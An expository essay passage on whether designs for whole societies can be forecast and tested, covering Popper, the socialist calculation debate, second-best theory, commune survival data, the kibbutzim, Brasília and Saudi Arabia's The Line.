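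AI systems have become good forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on its standard set of questions. In a contest that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists whether this skill extends to conditional forecasts as an open problem. Designs depend on conditional forecasts, which are the hardest to score because nobody can observe the result of the choice not made. If a city bans private cars, for example, nobody can see what would have happened without the ban.

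### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that there is a limit to all this that no improvement in method can remove. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

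The second premise is the important one. It rests on the idea that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, this person describes the rim, spokes and axle, and so has already invented it.

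This argument is convincing, but only for forecasts that contain the discovery. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs without predicting the inventions that will lower them, though they grant that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron". They can say that solar panels will probably cost less in 2030 than in 2013 without saying which material or factory process will make them cheaper. Similarly, someone could predict that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 without knowing any of the proof. Popper's second premise is therefore too broad as it stands, because people can predict some facts about future knowledge, including when it will be good enough for a given purpose, without possessing it.

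Popper could reply, as he argues in the same book, that a trend is not a law. A trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change, and those conditions may include discoveries. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends break, but they argue that the errors they measured already include the breaks in the historical record, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is a good answer for forecasts of a couple of decades about technologies like the 53 in their sample. It is weaker for forecasts that extend a curve for a century, or past the point where some physical limit applies.

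A trend forecast also needs something to measure. Nobody in 1900 could have extrapolated the cost of a transistor, since there were no transistor prices to extend. At best, a forecaster could have tracked a broader quantity, such as the cost of a calculation, through mechanical and then electronic machines. For a technology nobody has yet imagined, even the broader quantity may be missing, and in that case Popper's argument still applies in full.

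Popper's argument also still largely holds against predictions of history, which were his real target. Someone who in 1970 had correctly extrapolated the price of computing to 2010 would have known that most people could afford a powerful pocket-sized computer, but not that they would use it to argue with strangers, find a spouse or summon a taxi. Those uses depended on particular inventions and on what people chose to do with them.

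## What has to be shown for a design of a whole society?

People hardly ever adopt a design for a society in full, so nobody can check most designs by waiting to see what happens. Their proponents have to make the case in advance. In *Compass Points*, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2006) said this case must cover whether an alternative to present institutions is *desirable*, *viable* and *achievable*. A desirable design would make society better if it worked as intended. A viable one would keep producing those benefits once in place. An achievable one is within reach from where society is now. The tests are nested. Many desirable designs are not viable, and some viable ones are not achievable.

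Whether a design is desirable depends mostly on moral argument, but also on facts about how people would live under it. Wright complained that such writing tends to give little detail about institutions. The communist principle of giving to each according to need, for example, leaves open who would assess the needs and what would happen if they exceeded the supply.

Social scientists can judge viability using evidence from places that have tried something similar and research on how people respond to incentives. Wright's example of an unviable design is central planning, whose unintended effects defeated socialists' aims for it. Viability can also vary between countries. Wright suggested that a generous basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, might work where people have a strong work ethic and sense of obligation, but not in an atomised consumer society.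 A successful trial in Denmark would therefore be only weak evidence that a basic income would work in Texas.

Whether a design is achievable depends on who would support it, who would oppose it, how much power each side has and how conditions change over the years. Judging this means forecasting politics, and Wright warned that such judgments are especially prone to wishful thinking. Wright still thought viable designs worth studying even if nobody could yet achieve them, because conditions may change and because people are more likely to attempt what they believe could work. Belief can therefore affect what a society achieves, though it cannot affect a physical limit such as the speed of light. This is true, but it gives an author who wants change a motive to exaggerate how well a design would work.

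### Feasibility

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what it means to be able to bring something about. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) proposes that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable probability of success if they tried. This makes feasibility different from bare possibility. Someone with no medical training could perform successful brain surgery by sheer luck, but it isn't feasible for them because they would almost certainly fail. Feasibility is also different from likelihood. A father who is too lazy to get out of bed on Saturday will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey match, but going is feasible for him because he could easily get there if he tried.

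This definition separates two quantities that a forecast combines. If nobody can succeed without trying, then:

P(success) = P(people try) × P(success | people try)

A forecaster needs the chance that a plan will be seriously attempted multiplied by the chance that it will succeed if attempted, but feasibility concerns only the second. If there is a 15 per cent chance that a city council will seriously attempt to ban private cars, and a 70 per cent chance that it will succeed if it does, the forecast should be about 10 per cent, even though the ban is quite feasible. Quoting only the 10 per cent makes the plan sound impractical, when the main obstacle is that few councillors want it.

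Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, distinguished hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, from soft ones, such as economic, institutional and cultural conditions. Hard constraints rule a design out, while soft ones only make success less likely, and people can sometimes loosen them. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends a version of this account and illustrates how feasibility changes over time with the example of someone who knows no Portuguese, who cannot speak it fluently today but may be able to after studying it. Anyone who claims that a design is feasible therefore needs to say by when, as a forecaster does.

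The condition "if they tried" is harder to apply to a whole society. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, imagines everyone on Earth touching their own nose next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would very likely succeed, so the definition makes this more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score a goal. It would also make universal kindness a more feasible route to world peace than reforming the United Nations' peacekeeping force. Utopian writing often depends on everyone trying in this way. It is more realistic to ask what would happen if the design's supporters tried, and to forecast how everyone else would behave.

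A further difficulty is that nobody may be able to put a design into effect. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, suggests that democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea only through gradual evolution, without any person or group being able to bring it about. Southwood also points to several kinds of research that bear directly on institutions: whether their rules are consistent, whether they are stable over time, whether they depend on particular social norms and whether they are workable in practice. Research of the last kind can rule out a design by arithmetic, without an experiment. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a rough calculation of this kind against direct democracy. In such a calculation, if 10,000 citizens meet and each speaks for ten minutes, the debate will last 1,667 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days.

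### Is unwillingness an objection?

Critics of egalitarian designs often object that people are too selfish to live by them. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) grants for the sake of argument that people are that selfish, and replies "So what?" He accepts that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, but people can do many things they never will. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) gives the example of dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which most lecturers could easily do.

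Estlund then imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish and pleads that he can't bring himself to take it to the kerb because he is too selfish. Nobody would excuse him, and the answer would be the same if a second person, or all of humanity, made the same plea. Estlund concludes that even if selfishness is part of human nature, this does not refute a theory of justice that requires people to be less selfish.

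Southwood argues that this objection fails. The line between "won't" and "can't" is hard to draw. In a survey, Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot try to save someone drowning among them. Many people would excuse Phelps but not Bill. Stemplowska suggests asking whether any conceivable incentive, even immortality, would get the person to act. Bill would presumably take out his rubbish for a million pounds, so he is merely unwilling. By this test, most political selfishness is also unwillingness, which supports Estlund.

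However, Estlund's argument protects only principles, not designs. Estlund accepts that a proposal for actual institutions is "worthless" if it ignores how people are likely to behave. The difference is clearest in an economy imagined by the political theorist Joseph Carens. The state taxes and redistributes until everyone has the same income, yet everyone still works to earn as much as possible before tax. According to Estlund, justice might require a society to build these institutions and comply with them, even if people would not comply and building them would therefore be a disaster. Similarly, a professor who has a duty to accept and write a book review probably ought to turn it down if they will never write it.

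Human selfishness can be a decisive objection to a tax code, but it does not refute the claim that people ought to share equally. Estlund's argument therefore defends a design's ranking of values but not its forecasts. People who design ideal societies sometimes answer an objection to their forecasts by restating their values.

### The socialist calculation debate

The most thorough debate about whether a design for a society would work began shortly after the First World War. It was about whether planners could run an economy sensibly once the state owned all the land, machines and raw materials. Karl Marx had not left much of a plan. According to Wright, he argued that capitalism would destroy itself and expected the workers to build the alternative by experiment.

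Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, thought that socialists should design a whole society in advance. *Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism Revisited* quotes a 1919 text in which he proposed using the word "utopia" for any order of life that exists only in thought, whether or not it is possible. Utopias could then stand alongside "the constructions of engineers". Other engineers can work out from a drawing whether a bridge would stand, so people don't dismiss the drawing as fantasy just because the bridge does not exist yet. Neurath's idea resembles Wells's programme of inventing ideal societies and criticising them.

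Neurath himself designed an economy without money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* traces the design to his study of war economies, in which governments directed production towards physical needs instead of profit. Planners would use *calculation in kind*, comparing whole plans by their effects on food, housing, working hours, illness and even the time people spent walking, without trying to reduce these effects to a single number. For example, whether to save coal by demanding more human labour depends partly on whether solar heat might come into better use and partly on how much people care that future generations might freeze. Experts would draw up several plans and the people's representatives would choose one. In March 1919 Neurath became president of a central planning office in Bavaria, but the revolutionary governments soon fell, and he never found out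 whether his plan would have worked.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who had briefly and reluctantly worked with Neurath at the war ministry, argued that it could not. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, conceded that a socialist state could have money and let people trade consumer goods, so that a beer drinker could swap his ration of soft drinks for more beer. The state could also decide whether it wanted 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. The problem was how to produce them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

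1. To produce efficiently, planners have to compare the costs of different methods.
2. Each method uses a different mixture of steel, coal, land and labour, so a comparison needs a common unit.
3. Market prices provide this unit, because they reflect what each input is worth in its other uses.
4. Nothing else can do so in a complex economy.
5. If the state owns all the inputs, nobody buys or sells them, and they have no market prices.
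6. So socialist planners cannot tell which method costs least.

Mises gave the example of choosing between a hydroelectric scheme and a bigger coal mine. Planners could list the cement, turbines, pit props and hours of work that each would need. But without prices they could not tell which project required the greater sacrifice.

Neurath replied that the captain of a battleship manages without prices. The captain considers the ship's speed, the range of the guns and the stock of torpedoes, and needs no formula for exchanging torpedoes for armour. This works in battle because the captain has one overriding aim and a fixed set of supplies. An economy also has to decide how many torpedoes to make when the same steel could go into tractors or hospital beds, so the comparison describes it poorly. But Mises also admitted that money leaves things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks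 would spoil.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange attacked the fourth step in 1936 and 1937. As Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes, Lange's planning board would set prices itself, raising them where there were shortages and lowering them where there were surpluses. In symbols:

new price = old price + k × (demand − supply)

Here k is a positive number that determines how quickly the board reacts. If factories order 120 tonnes of steel and the mills offer 100, the board raises the price until the two match. The board would tell managers to take these prices as given, to use the cheapest combination of inputs and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. It could find its errors by looking at which warehouses were emptying, so it would not have to solve equations for the whole economy. Lange expected this system to direct long-term investment better than capitalism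 and to distribute income more equally, since nobody would earn income from capital. He suggested that socialists put up a statue of Mises in the great hall of the planning board to thank him for making them face the problem.

Many economists thought Lange had won. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist on Mises's side, disagreed. The historian Jacek Kochanowicz summarises Hayek's objections in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, an inspector would have to work out what every other method would have cost. This would take a great many inspectors, and it was unclear what would keep the managers honest.

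Hayek's best-known argument, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it is local and short-lived, such as which ship has an empty hold this week or which machine is idle. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise on it, even if they never learn why. A board that adjusts the prices of broad categories of goods every few months cannot use such knowledge in time. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), a chapter in the tradition of Mises and Hayek, argues that economists missed this because their models assumed that all the information was available and unchanging, which would make planning just a matter of solving equations.

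Mises claimed that rational planning was impossible. After Lange's reply, the more defensible claim was that planning would work worse than a market. This claim is about degree, and a theoretical argument can show where a design is likely to go wrong but not how badly.

### The Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet government planned most of its economy from the late 1920s until shortly before the country broke up in 1991. It used money, which Neurath's design did not, and its planners did not adjust prices to clear shortages, as Lange's design required, so it tested neither design. Industrial output grew fast for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Mises's prediction that under socialism the wheels would turn but "run to no effect". But the forced collectivisation of farms brought a famine that killed millions, and by the 1970s growth was slowing and shortages were chronic.

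The economist Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in a foreword to the same 1990 edition that planners set 22 million prices and over 90 million work quotas. He said official statistics showed 234 of 277 basic consumer goods missing from state shops. Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism and gave no source for most of his figures. The planners' rule for profits is more telling. They set a firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a manager who spent more earned more, which is the kind of incentive problem Hayek had predicted.

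Defenders of planning can blame Soviet shortages on dictatorship, war and the country's initial poverty. Defenders of Mises can reply that Soviet planners survived only by copying prices and techniques from market economies, much as Mises thought city-owned firms learned from private ones. A single country cannot settle this, but the Soviet system spread to Eastern Europe after 1945, and similar shortages appeared in countries with very different histories. East Germany fell far behind West Germany, though Soviet reparations account for part of the gap. This is strong evidence against Soviet-style planning but weaker evidence against untried designs.

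In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run the industries it was nationalising. Beer's system, Cybersyn, used telex machines to send production figures from factories to a computer in Santiago. A program checked the figures for anything unusual and alerted the factory first, so that officials higher up would hear of a problem only if the factory failed to fix it. Beer hoped this would leave workers and managers more freedom than Soviet planning did.

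In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, and officials used the telex network to find working trucks and send them where supplies were short. This helped the government survive the strike, but a military coup overthrew it the following September. Cybersyn is best known for its operations room, with futuristic chairs and wall screens, but the room was a prototype, and nobody ever ran the economy from it.

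The strike resembled Neurath's battleship, because for a few weeks the government had one urgent aim and a limited number of trucks. The network's success shows that fast reporting helps in an emergency, but it shows little about Mises's problem, because Cybersyn did not have to work out what the factories' inputs were worth in other uses.

### Would more computing change the answer?

Maltsev recalls a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a complete and consistent plan for the following year. Lange, by contrast, wrote in a 1967 essay that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and he compared the market to an old-fashioned calculating device.

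There was already a method for doing such calculations. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed what is now *linear programming*, which finds the plan x that does best by some goal without using more inputs than there are:

maximise c · x, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

Here b lists the available inputs, A gives the amount of each input that each activity uses, and c gives the value of each activity's output. The solution also yields a "shadow price" for every input, which is how much more planners could achieve with one extra unit of it. Mises was therefore wrong that only a market can produce a common unit. But somebody has to supply A and b, which contain the knowledge that Hayek thought planners could not collect, and c, which contains society's ranking of values.

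The size of the problem is also in dispute. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), supposed that a computer could solve a plan with about 12 million variables in one second. If planners also had to distinguish goods by place and date, they might have a thousand times as many variables, and standard methods would then take about a thousand years. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell had argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that much quicker methods would be enough, because most products use only a few other products directly and planners need only a good approximation. Computing speed is probably the weakest objection to planning, and it gets weaker each year.

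Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that large companies already plan on this scale, since Walmart coordinates a vast supply chain without its departments trading with one another. But Walmart pays market prices for nearly everything it buys, so it is another of the planned islands in a market economy that Mises described. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that computing power doesn't solve the problem, because people discover much of the relevant knowledge only by competing in a market.

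AI is a more serious challenge to Hayek than faster arithmetic, because it could collect knowledge as well as process it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that AI can put local know-how into a form people can use elsewhere, which would favour more central control, at least within firms. If a system can see from cameras and messages that a machine is idle, its owner no longer needs a price to make use of that fact. AI might also catch more of the managers who hide spare capacity to get an easier target, though it is harder to see how it would stop them from trying. And it would not tell planners what to put in c. The old argument that planners could never know enough has weakened, but nobody has run a modern economy this way, so the case for planning still rests on a forecast.

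### Changing one thing at a time

Popper thought people should not attempt such designs at all. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*, he contrasted *utopian engineering*, which remakes a whole society according to a blueprint, with *piecemeal engineering*, which reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and compares the results with what the reformers expected. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) describes a similar approach, diagnosing particular injustices and proposing narrowly targeted solutions, as perhaps the most straightforward way to pursue reform.

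Popper's main argument against redesigning a whole society at once was that people learn from mistakes only if they can tell which decision was the mistake. Suppose a government introduces ten reforms in the same year and the economy shrinks. Nine may have helped while the tenth did great damage, or all ten may have done a little harm. Even if the effects simply add up, separating them would take at least eleven comparable cases with different combinations of reforms, and one country provides only one. Popper added that remaking a society takes concentrated power, and that rulers with such power tend to silence complaints, which are the best evidence that something is going wrong. He also thought people agree more readily on what is intolerable now than on what an ideal society would be like.

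Neurath, by contrast, rejected gradual and partial socialisation, and held that planning had to cover the whole economy from above. One reason to think so is that some changes are good only in combination. In Estlund's example, a patient will die unless one doctor cuts and another stitches, but if nobody is going to stitch, cutting only makes the death agonising. Sweden faced a similar problem in 1967, when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. It switched all vehicles overnight because moving the lorries first would have been dangerous.

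This also weakens Popper's argument about learning. Trying ten reforms one at a time shows what each does without the other nine. If each pair of reforms can affect each other's results, there are 45 more effects to discover, and changing one thing at a time reveals none of them. Changing everything at once would not reveal them either, so they are not a reason to do that. Reformers can instead identify the parts that depend on each other and introduce those together. For example, a city that wants to ban cars can build the trams and bring in the ban in one district, without redesigning its schools. Popper could accept this approach, since he allowed piecemeal reforms to be large as long as the reformers were ready for surprises.

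### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster generalized the point about combinations in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An ideal economy meets a list of conditions, such as competition in every industry and a charge for every harm that a firm does to others. They showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily help. A change that brings a society closer to an ideal design can therefore make it worse.

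A monopoly that pollutes is a simple example. A monopolist restricts output to keep its price high, which is bad for customers but also limits the pollution. Suppose customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make and does 24 of damage to the neighbours. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 40 units at a price of 60. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition brings the price down to 20 and output doubles. The government could also tax each unit by 24 to make producers pay for the pollution. The "gain from output" below is what the goods are worth to buyers minus the cost of making them. The tax doesn't count as a loss because the government can spend it.

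| Policy | Units made | Gain from output | Pollution damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 40 | 2,400 | 960 | 1,440 |
| Competition, no tax | 80 | 3,200 | 1,920 | 1,280 |
| Monopoly with tax | 28 | 1,848 | 672 | 1,176 |
| Competition with tax | 56 | 2,912 | 1,344 | 1,568 |

The best policy is to break up the monopoly and impose the tax together. Either reform alone makes society worse off, in the case of the tax because the monopolist was already producing too little. A cautious government that tried just one would reasonably conclude that it had been a mistake, and might never try both together.

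The theory does not show that partial reforms usually fail. If each unit did less than 20 worth of damage, breaking up the monopoly would help even without the tax. Whether a step towards an ideal is an improvement depends on the size of its benefits and harms, so a reformer has to estimate both for each step instead of assuming that every step helps.

Evidence from a partly adopted design can also mislead in either direction. If a car ban fails in a city without trams, that is much weaker evidence against a plan that includes both than against a ban alone. Many basic income trials pay a few thousand people with money from a charity or government outside the trial, so even a successful one doesn't test the taxes that would fund a national scheme. Communes and planned cities raise the same problem, because nearly all of them traded with an ordinary economy outside.

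Supporters of a failed design often use this to argue that nobody has ever tried it properly. Sometimes they are right, but anyone can say it after any failure. The reply deserves more credit if they specified beforehand which parts depend on which, and what would happen if people adopted only some of them. An economist who wanted both reforms in the table could predict that breaking up the monopoly alone would reduce the net benefit by 160, and that adding the tax would then raise it by 288. If the first prediction came true, the bad result would be some evidence for the full design. Supporters who insist that no partial result could count against their design cannot use partial successes as evidence for it either, so they are asking a whole society to adopt it with only an argument to support it.

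## What happened when planned societies were built?

Small groups have lived in communities of their own design for centuries, and a few governments have built whole cities to a plan. The United States has especially long records of communes, dating back to at least 1663. Enough of these communes have closed for researchers to compare how long different kinds last.

### How long communes last

The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). He counted 88 religious communes and 112 secular ones, many of them socialist. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 5 per cent of religious communes and 13 per cent of secular ones closed each year. *Where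 Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier count of 143 communes, in which 63 per cent of religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of secular ones.

One explanation is that religious communes ask more of their members. A commune survives only if people work for the common store, though each would be better off leaving the work to others. Unpleasant rules, such as bans on sex or tobacco, put off people who just want free meals, so the members who remain can trust one another more. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this by recording the restrictions and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed. Religious communes had more than twice as many of these requirements as secular ones, and the stricter religious communes lasted longer. Among secular communes, strictness made no detectable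 difference. The theory predicts that it should, because giving up tobacco is as hard for an atheist as for a believer. Perhaps people resent a sacrifice less when they think it is sacred. The link between strictness and survival could also arise because communes that last longer have more time to add rules and to leave records of them.

Another explanation is that members of a secular commune can see whether it is giving them the better life it promised. A religious commune's most important forecast is about the next life, so no living member can check it. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whom Bader and colleagues quote, argued that religious communes "postpone potential failure until the next life".

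Bader and colleagues doubted that religion itself was responsible. They used directories of American communes from 1995 and 2000 to trace what had happened to 454 groups. Over those five years, 86 per cent of the religious communes survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But when they held constant the communes' size, age, land ownership and several other features, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5, doubling the membership raised the odds by about 39 per cent, and older communes also did better. Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion".

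That conclusion goes too far. Gaps in the data cut this comparison to 233 communes, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Religious communes still had about 1.5 times the odds of survival of the others after the adjustment, down from about 1.8 times before it. If religion helps communes last, religious communes will tend to be older, as they were in this sample, so comparing communes of the same age hides part of religion's effect. The directories also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a Christian group that has lived communally for centuries.

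Even the overall failure rate is uncertain. Bader and colleagues started with 550 communes and dropped 96 that they could not trace. Of the remaining 454, 85 had closed within five years, or 19 per cent. If all the untraced communes had closed too, the rate would be 33 per cent.

Survival is also a poor measure of success, as Bader and colleagues acknowledge. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have lasted since the eighteenth century, but only a handful of members remain. A commune that closes after five years may still have given its members a good life during that time, or influenced people who never lived there.

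A count of closures also doesn't show what went wrong. It gives every closure equal weight, although some are better evidence against a commune's design than others. One Californian commune in the sample closed because its land was sold. Another, in Colorado, blamed "improper leadership" and the lack of any procedure for settling conflicts. A third broke up when key members had to attend to their families.

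### Three ways a built design can fail

A planned society may disappoint because its designers made a wrong forecast, because nobody carried out the design as drawn, or because people came to reject its values. Suppose a commune plans to replace private kitchens with a shared one, so that members will save money and spend more time together:

| What went wrong | In the commune | What it counts against |
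|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | Members build the kitchen and use it as planned, but meals cost more and people quarrel | The claim that this arrangement would produce these benefits |
| Design not carried out | The money runs out before the kitchen is finished | The plan for getting there, including its budget |
| Values rejected | The kitchen saves money, but members decide they would rather eat with their own families | The assumption that people would go on wanting this |

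People refute a design for a society most clearly when they carry it out, still want its intended result, and don't get it. Even then, they have shown only that it fails in conditions like their own.

If nobody carried out the design, its central forecast remains untested, but failure to build it can still be evidence that it is not feasible. One commune that runs out of money may have been unlucky, but if twenty well-organised groups try and none can afford the kitchen it requires, the design is probably too expensive. If the designer also promised that the kitchen would be finished by June, that forecast about construction was wrong.

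If a design depends on people embracing its values, their rejection of those values refutes the design, though it does not show that the values are mistaken. Many designs do depend on this, because their designers expect life in the new society to change what people want. When people reject the values, that forecast has also proved wrong.

### The kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim are probably the best test of an egalitarian design, because their members followed it almost completely for decades. Socialist Jewish immigrants founded the first one, Degania, in 1910. Members owned almost nothing privately, ate in a communal dining hall and received an equal share of the income whatever work they did. Children lived together in separate houses, partly to free women from their traditional role. The founders hoped to create a "new human being" who would put the group first. Unlike Soviet citizens,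 members could leave whenever they liked.

Economists would expect the most productive members of such a community to leave for better pay, less productive people to apply to join, and members to let others do the work. The economist Ran Abramitzky looked for all three problems in Israeli censuses and surveys.

The evidence on laziness is mixed. In each of four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis, both in cities and in the countryside, though hours do not measure effort. By 2005 some kibbutzim had moved to unequal pay. Members of those that still shared equally rated their own kibbutz's work ethic lower than members of the others did, even when Abramitzky compared kibbutzim of similar wealth. They also reported a better social atmosphere. Members had kept one another working mainly through gossip and disapproval. A veteran of Degania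 recalled that nobody would say a word to a shirker, but the mood in the dining hall that evening would make him leave the next morning.

The evidence fits the other two predictions better. Abramitzky followed 1,577 people who lived on a kibbutz in 1983, and 343 of them, or 22 per cent, had left by 1995. More educated and skilled people were more likely to leave, and this pattern was stronger than among people leaving other rural areas for the city. Very few outsiders moved in, partly because the kibbutzim screened applicants, but those who did had been earning about 20 per cent less than those who did not.

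The kibbutzim discouraged members from leaving in several ways. Those who left took only a modest sum, since the kibbutz owned their houses and savings. For many years kibbutzim also discouraged or forbade university study. When they began to allow it, they favoured subjects such as agronomy over law, which would also have been useful outside the kibbutz.

These methods stopped working well enough in the 1980s and 1990s. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation made loans cheap, and could not repay when the government raised interest rates. A high-tech boom then increased what skilled members could earn elsewhere. From the late 1990s most kibbutzim let members keep part of their earnings, and by 2004 only about 15 per cent still shared everything equally.

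The debt crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky compare richer and poorer kibbutzim in something close to an experiment. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept more of their equality, since anyone who left a rich kibbutz gave up more. Belief also mattered, as kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep full equal sharing.

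The kibbutzim failed partly because members rejected their founding values and partly because the founders' forecast was wrong. The two are connected because the founders expected a communal upbringing to produce committed socialists, but each generation was less ideological than the last. The grandchildren had been born into the arrangement and had never chosen it. But a loss of faith can't be the whole explanation, since wealth made such a difference. Many members probably still approved of equality but were unwilling to make the sacrifices it had come to require.

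This shows that the founders' design fails when members are free to leave and can earn much more elsewhere. But equal sharing did work for more than half a century, and for many years kibbutz members lived better than the average Israeli, so a critic who predicted in 1910 that nobody would work without higher pay was also wrong. Nye (2020), in *The Limits of the Commune*, a review of Abramitzky's later book, attributes the early success to ideological commitment, careful rules about behaviour and entry, and the special circumstances of Israel's founding. Public bodies supported the kibbutzim because the settlements helped to settle and defend the country. A community that adopted the same rules elsewhere would not have those circumstances.

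### Brasília

Brazil's government moved the capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in April 1960, less than four years after construction began. The planner Lúcio Costa had designed the city around two crossing axes, with ministries along one and housing along the other. The housing consisted of *superquadras*, large blocks of similar apartment buildings set among lawns, with schools and shops nearby. His plan had no traditional streets lined with shops and houses. The architects hoped that officials of every rank would live side by side in the same kind of building, and that this would weaken Brazil's class divisions.

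Brasília's monumental centre and superquadras look much as Costa drew them, but most residents live outside the planned city. The political scientist James Scott reports in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements the planners had not anticipated, while the planned city had less than half of its projected 557,000 residents. In 2022 the Federal District, which contains Brasília and its surrounding towns, had about 2.8 million people, fewer than a tenth of whom lived in the planned centre.

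The anthropologist James Holston, who did fieldwork in Brasília, wrote in *The Modernist City* (1989) that its planners designed a city for civil servants and made little provision for the tens of thousands of labourers who were building it. Many of the labourers stayed, occupied land illegally and demanded houses. The government responded by founding towns on the outskirts, starting with Taguatinga in 1958, though Costa had wanted no satellite towns until the centre was full. Brasília came to have a prosperous centre surrounded by poorer suburbs, like other Brazilian cities, but its bus journeys were longer. Holston argued that this happened because the planners imagined a society without Brazil's inequalities, and so had no plan for dealing with them.

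Residents also changed the centre. Costa planned for the shops to face the gardens of the superquadras, with deliveries at the back, but shopkeepers turned them round to face the road, which recreated a shopping street. Some senior officials left their apartments for private houses across the lake. People coined the word *brasilite* for the malaise of living in a city without street corners.

Scott argued more generally that planners who want a society to look orderly on paper overlook the practical knowledge and informal arrangements that keep it going, much as Hayek thought economic planners did. In Brasília, the planned city depended on the unplanned one for its builders, cleaners and cooks. Scott also examined Soviet farms and other schemes, which makes the pattern more convincing. But his account of Brasília draws heavily on Holston's, so the two books are not independent evidence about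 the city.

There is also a good case that Brasília succeeded. President Juscelino Kubitschek's main aim was to move the capital inland and develop the interior, and both happened. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, made the city a World Heritage Site in 1987. Apartments in the superquadras are expensive because people like the trees, the quiet and the short walk to school. The Federal District also scores higher than any Brazilian state on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. That score is weak evidence for Costa's plan, though, because well-paid federal jobs would have raised incomes in a capital of any design. Costa himself visited the central bus station in the 1980s, found it full of people from the satellite towns, and said that the reality was larger and more beautiful than his dream.

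All three kinds of failure occurred in Brasília. The planners' forecasts of the population and of where the builders would go were wrong. The government did not build in the order Costa wanted. Shopkeepers rejected the idea of a city without streets, and richer residents rejected shared housing. The hope that similar buildings would weaken class divisions was only partly tested, because the poorest workers rarely got to live in them. But a plan for a capital has to work for the people who build and clean it, so leaving them out was a mistake in the design that more faithful construction would not have corrected.

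### The Line

The Line is a city that Saudi Arabia announced in 2021 as part of NEOM, a huge development near the Red Sea. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes a plan for nine million people to live between two mirrored walls 170 kilometres long, 500 metres high and 200 metres apart, without cars or ordinary streets. In April 2024, well before the project stalled, Bloomberg reported that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres by 2030.

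| | Announced | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 170 km | Earthworks and foundations; no completed section |
| Population | 9 million, with 1.5 million by 2030 | No residents; by 2024 officials already expected fewer than 300,000 by 2030 |
| First phase | 2030 | No longer a priority before 2030 |
| Stadium for the 2034 World Cup | 46,000 seats | On hold, with no completion date |

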